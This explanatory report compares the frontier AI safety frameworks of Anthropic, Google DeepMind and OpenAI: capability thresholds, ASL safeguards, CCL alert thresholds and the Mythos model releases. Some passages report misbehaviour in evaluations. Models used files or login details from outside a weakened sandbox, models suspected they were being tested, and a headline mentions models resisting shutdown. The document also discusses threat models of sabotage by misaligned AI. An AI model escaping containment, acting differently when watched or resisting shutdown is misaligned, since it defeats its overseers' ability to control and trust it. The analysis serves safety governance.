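| Method | Result for the generalist | Main weakness |
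|---|---|---|
| Highest-category rule | Medium, below the specialist | Can't register a combination |
| Publishing all levels | Three Mediums are visible | Requires no action |
| Second-highest level as tie-breaker | Still below the specialist | Helps only when the highest levels match |
| Acting at one High or three Mediums | Triggers a response | Would also have caught o3-mini and deep research |
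| Testing the whole intrusion | Triggers a response if the model succeeds | Covers only the scenarios on the list |
| Judging total risk | Depends on the reviewers | Hard for outsiders to check |

Testing whole attacks is the best of these methods for combinations that a developer can foresee, because it produces direct evidence and can have a published threshold. A judgment of total risk is more useful for the other combinations, if reviewers must explain which ones they considered. Neither method would have changed how the models behind the Hugging Face break-in were treated merely by raising a Medium rating to High, since GPT-5.6 Sol was already High in two categories. The public record so far contains no catastrophe caused by a model rated only Medium in every category, so the danger from such a model remains hypothetical.

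## How Anthropic and Google DeepMind let one area decide

When one capability becomes dangerous, a developer can change how it handles the whole model or only that capability. Google DeepMind sets its thresholds area by area. Anthropic began in 2023 with a single label for the whole model and has since moved most of the way toward treating each area separately. But in April 2026 it withheld a whole model from the public because of one capability, which its policy did not list.

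### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic used "AI Safety Level" (ASL) to mean both a set of safeguards and the models that needed them. A model became an ASL-3 model if it could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate on its own, so its highest-risk category determined its numbered level.

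In October 2024, Anthropic began using "ASL" to refer only to safeguards, so that it could match them to specific capabilities "rather than broad model categories," according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Anthropic also decided that early signs of self-replication didn't justify ASL-3 protection, so they would no longer trigger it automatically and would only prompt further tests and faster preparation. Under the old rule, those signs alone could have put an otherwise harmless model under every ASL-3 safeguard.

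By May 2025, ASL-3 had two parts, a Deployment Standard against misuse by customers and a Security Standard against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic had to apply both to a model that reached the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make CBRN weapons. If a model reached the threshold for automating junior AI research, Anthropic had to apply the Security Standard and make a written case that it had dealt with the risks of a misaligned model.

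### The ASL-3 activation for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first activated ASL-3 on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, and did so only because of CBRN risk. It had not established that the model had crossed the CBRN threshold, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. It released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, under ASL-2. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had started building the safeguards before any model required them because it expected one to need them soon.

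Anthropic aimed the deployment safeguards narrowly at CBRN weapons. They included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests and answers. The safeguards did not change how Opus 4 helped someone with a contract or a computer program.

The security measures applied to the whole model, because a thief who copies the weights gets all of its abilities. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) describes one measure, a limit on outbound network traffic. The weights are very large, so the limit slows down anyone trying to copy them and gives the company more time to notice.

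Eight days before the activation, Anthropic had narrowed the Security Standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the weights. It argued that the CBRN danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they would more likely get one through a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards on almost any question, than through theft. The argument is reasonable, but the timing makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic could have met the earlier standard.

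Misuse safeguards and security combine differently when a model crosses several thresholds. Suppose each crossed threshold *i* requires a set of misuse safeguards *Dᵢ* and a security level *sᵢ*. The model then needs every safeguard in every *Dᵢ*, but only one security level:

required security = max(sᵢ) over all crossed thresholds.

A company with no overall rating therefore still needs something like the highest-category rule for security.

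### What the 2026 policy did to the label

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4, from July, is the latest. It has four thresholds, each with its own plan.

| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|
| A model significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 |
| A model can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on the likeliest routes to an attack |
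| A widely trusted AI system could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Publish its findings on the system's abilities, tendencies and monitoring |
| AI can replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or dramatically accelerates AI progress | Pursue much stronger security, record and analyze all critical development work, and test its models' alignment systematically |

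Anthropic now uses "ASL" only as a name for protections it already has in place. It stopped defining higher levels in advance because it found fixed lists of controls too rigid, and it now prefers that developers make a strong argument for safety. It also separated its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, concludes that honesty about such limits is better than promises a company won't keep. It adds that the policy's effect depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how competitors react.

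Anthropic dropped the label but still judges overall risk. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which must assess each danger separately and then give an overall assessment in words. The policy has no formula for combining the separate assessments into the overall one. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible," the risk from new ones low, and the risk from misalignment very low. It concluded that catastrophic risks overall remained low, which matches the highest of those three judgments.

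### Claude Mythos Preview

That system card, from April 2026, was the first under the rewritten policy. Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and turn them into working attacks without human help. It solved each of the 35 problems that Anthropic used from a public set of hacking challenges in all 10 attempts. On a larger test of reproducing known flaws in real software, it scored 83%, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. Outside testers reported that it was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that they thought would take an expert more than 10 hours. They concluded that it could attack at least small networks with weak security.

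Anthropic released the model only to a few partners, who would use it to find and fix flaws through a program called Project Glasswing. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements." It explained that the same skills could speed up attacks if the model were widely available. The policy had no cybersecurity threshold, and version 3.4 still has none.

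One dangerous capability changed how Anthropic treated the whole model. People outside the program could not use Mythos Preview for anything, including writing and mathematics, although only its hacking ability had caused concern. Within the program, Anthropic treated the risk areas separately. It screened biology requests with classifiers in real time but only monitored cybersecurity requests, because blocking them would have stopped the partners from doing the work they had joined to do.

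### A danger missing from the list

A danger outside a policy's fixed list of areas doesn't change the result, no matter how severe it is. This is true whether the company uses the highest-category rule, an average, a vote or the any-one trigger. For example, Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview to everyone in April 2026 and still followed its policy.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, a July 2025 comparison of developers' tests, credits Anthropic with detailed, quantitative cybersecurity results and notes that the company tracked this area in its policy without a formal threshold. Anthropic's staff could see the danger growing, but better testing would not have helped because there was no threshold for the results to cross.

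A defender of the policy could answer that Anthropic reserves it for the worst outcomes, which it describes as existential threats or a fundamental destabilization of global systems. Hacking may cause enormous damage without reaching that point. Anthropic's separate compliance framework has a much lower threshold and covers harms including any single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. Anthropic also restricted the model on its own judgment, even though the policy had no rule that applied.

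But outsiders can rely less on a company's judgment than on a written threshold. A written threshold would probably not have changed Anthropic's April decision, but it would have given the company a standard to meet before it made a similar model generally available two months later. OpenAI had to say whether Astra had crossed its Critical threshold, while Anthropic had no such requirement for Mythos Preview, and less cautious leaders could have released the model without breaking a commitment.

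Adding the missing area would raise the chance of a false alarm only modestly, from 18.5% with four thresholds to 22.6% with five, assuming the 5% false-crossing rate from the earlier illustration. It wouldn't help with other dangers that nobody has listed yet. Anthropic's policy partly allows for these, because its four threats are a minimum for Risk Reports and the company must explain how it chooses which threats to assess.

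### One model with two sets of safeguards

In June 2026, Anthropic released a model with Mythos-class hacking skills, restricting part of it instead of withholding it entirely. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduces one model under two names. Fable 5 was available to everyone, but when a request touched certain topics, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

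The current pair, from November, works the same way. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organizations can apply for Mythos through one program for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes what Fable does with everyone else's requests:

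| Area | What Fable 5.2 blocks | Which model answers instead | Change in blocks since Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | High-risk tasks, such as writing exploits or testing a network by attacking it | Claude Opus 4.8 | About 60% fewer |
| Biology | Most research tasks | Claude Opus 5 | About 40% fewer |

Total blocks fell by about 55%. If these two areas accounted for all blocks, cybersecurity must have made up about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's, since 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%. Cybersecurity, the area without a threshold, therefore seems to have caused most of the everyday restrictions.

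Anthropic's biology safeguards follow from a threshold. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one. Anthropic assessed the model's cybersecurity skills in a separate part of the card, outside the evaluations its policy requires. It acknowledged that the cybersecurity classifiers would still block some harmless requests because it wanted a wide safety margin while it improved them.

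This arrangement is much less wasteful than withholding a whole model, but it addresses only misuse, not harm the model might cause on its own. Anthropic tested for such harm with more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the tasks, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. However, the new models suspected more often than other recent Claude models that they were being tested, which makes their behavior in real use harder to predict.

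### A threshold that no model had crossed

Anthropic's automated-research threshold doesn't fit the choice between a whole model and one capability, because the company can meet it even if no particular model has. One way is for the company to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. In the policy's example, normal progress multiplies a model's effective scale by 9 in a year, so progress at double the rate would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9) in the same time.

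On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. In its system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic had judged, with stated uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the system card assesses a single model, while the filing concerns where the company's research is heading.

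The decision was close even on past data. Anthropic had reported in August that AI progress was speeding up by less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold in July, although it agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. By METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would mean a 76-fold gain instead of an 81-fold one, and the difference is far too small to matter much. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved still leaned toward thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July.

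In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not crossed the second biology threshold but objected to the company's conclusion about research. He argued that, given METR's estimates, nobody could be confident that internal use of the model wasn't speeding up progress.

Most requirements this threshold triggers apply to the whole company, including tighter security, fuller records of AI development and outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports. The policy requires Anthropic to delay development or release only in some circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. So far, the finding has changed the company's obligations more than its treatment of any model, and Anthropic said in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications.

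### Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, the company explained that it identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then sets each CCL at the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to do so.

The latest version found is Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (April 2026). The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* divides the framework's thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), into two groups. One covers misuse, which includes CBRN, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, and the other covers machine-learning research and misalignment. Each CCL has an approach to safeguards and a recommended security level. Google doesn't combine the CCLs into an overall rating, although a model that crossed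 two of them would need the higher of the two security levels. The same update added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some areas, according to a note appended to an earlier announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025).

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from February 2025, also includes an earlier warning called an "alert threshold", a test result indicating that a model may reach a CCL before the next round of tests. If *C* is the score that corresponds to the CCL, and *g* is the most that models could improve between tests, the alert threshold can be at most *C* − *g*. For example, if *C* were 80 and *g* were 15, the threshold could be at most 65. A model that scored 64 could then reach at most 79 before the next tests.

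*g* is hard to estimate. Anthropic's first policy included a similar buffer, based on a sixfold increase in effective computing power, but the company dropped it in 2024 because the science was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. Anthropic's measurements for Mythos Preview showed that its models' general capabilities had been improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it divided the trend. At those rates, the 15 points in the example would become between 28 and 65, and a model that scored 64 could pass the CCL long before the next test.

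Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the CCL, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a record of Google's document. Google had given the model extra cybersecurity tests because its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, had also reached the alert threshold. ConductAtlas adds that safeguards stayed active for both cybersecurity and CBRN. The alert thus led to more scrutiny of cybersecurity but did not hold back the model.

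Google had seen the same pattern before. The November 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's comparison describes a model that triggered the alert for helping human attackers but reached neither of the two cybersecurity CCLs. That alert relied on eight challenges covering four skills: scouting a target, building tools, using them and avoiding detection. When model after model triggers the alert, it no longer shows how close each new one is to the CCL, and the decision depends on follow-up tests and the judgment of Google's staff.

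Anthropic applied the full ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. Google instead responds to an alert by testing further, and may conclude that the model is still below the CCL. If that conclusion is wrong, a dangerous model would lack the safeguards for that level.

### Persuasion returns on a different list

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google added harmful manipulation to its framework. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes Google's definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts." A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests for this risk, some with human participants.

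Google's definition is narrower than OpenAI's old category because it applies only in high-stakes contexts that Google has identified, which may make it easier to test. Whether one area can decide a model's rating depends first on which company built the model. A highly manipulative model could cross a formal threshold at Google but none at OpenAI or Anthropic, and a model with exceptional hacking skills could cross one at Google or OpenAI but none at Anthropic.

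| Policy | Areas covered | Single label for the model? | What one crossing triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1 (2023, superseded) | Catastrophic misuse; self-replication | Yes, its ASL | A higher ASL for the whole model |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025, superseded) | CBRN; AI research | No, ASL referred to safeguards | The Deployment Standard, the Security Standard or both, depending on the threshold |
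| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Known and new chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | No, but Risk Reports assess overall risk in words | Anthropic's plan for that threshold |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | CBRN; cybersecurity; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research and misalignment | No | The safeguards and security level for that CCL |
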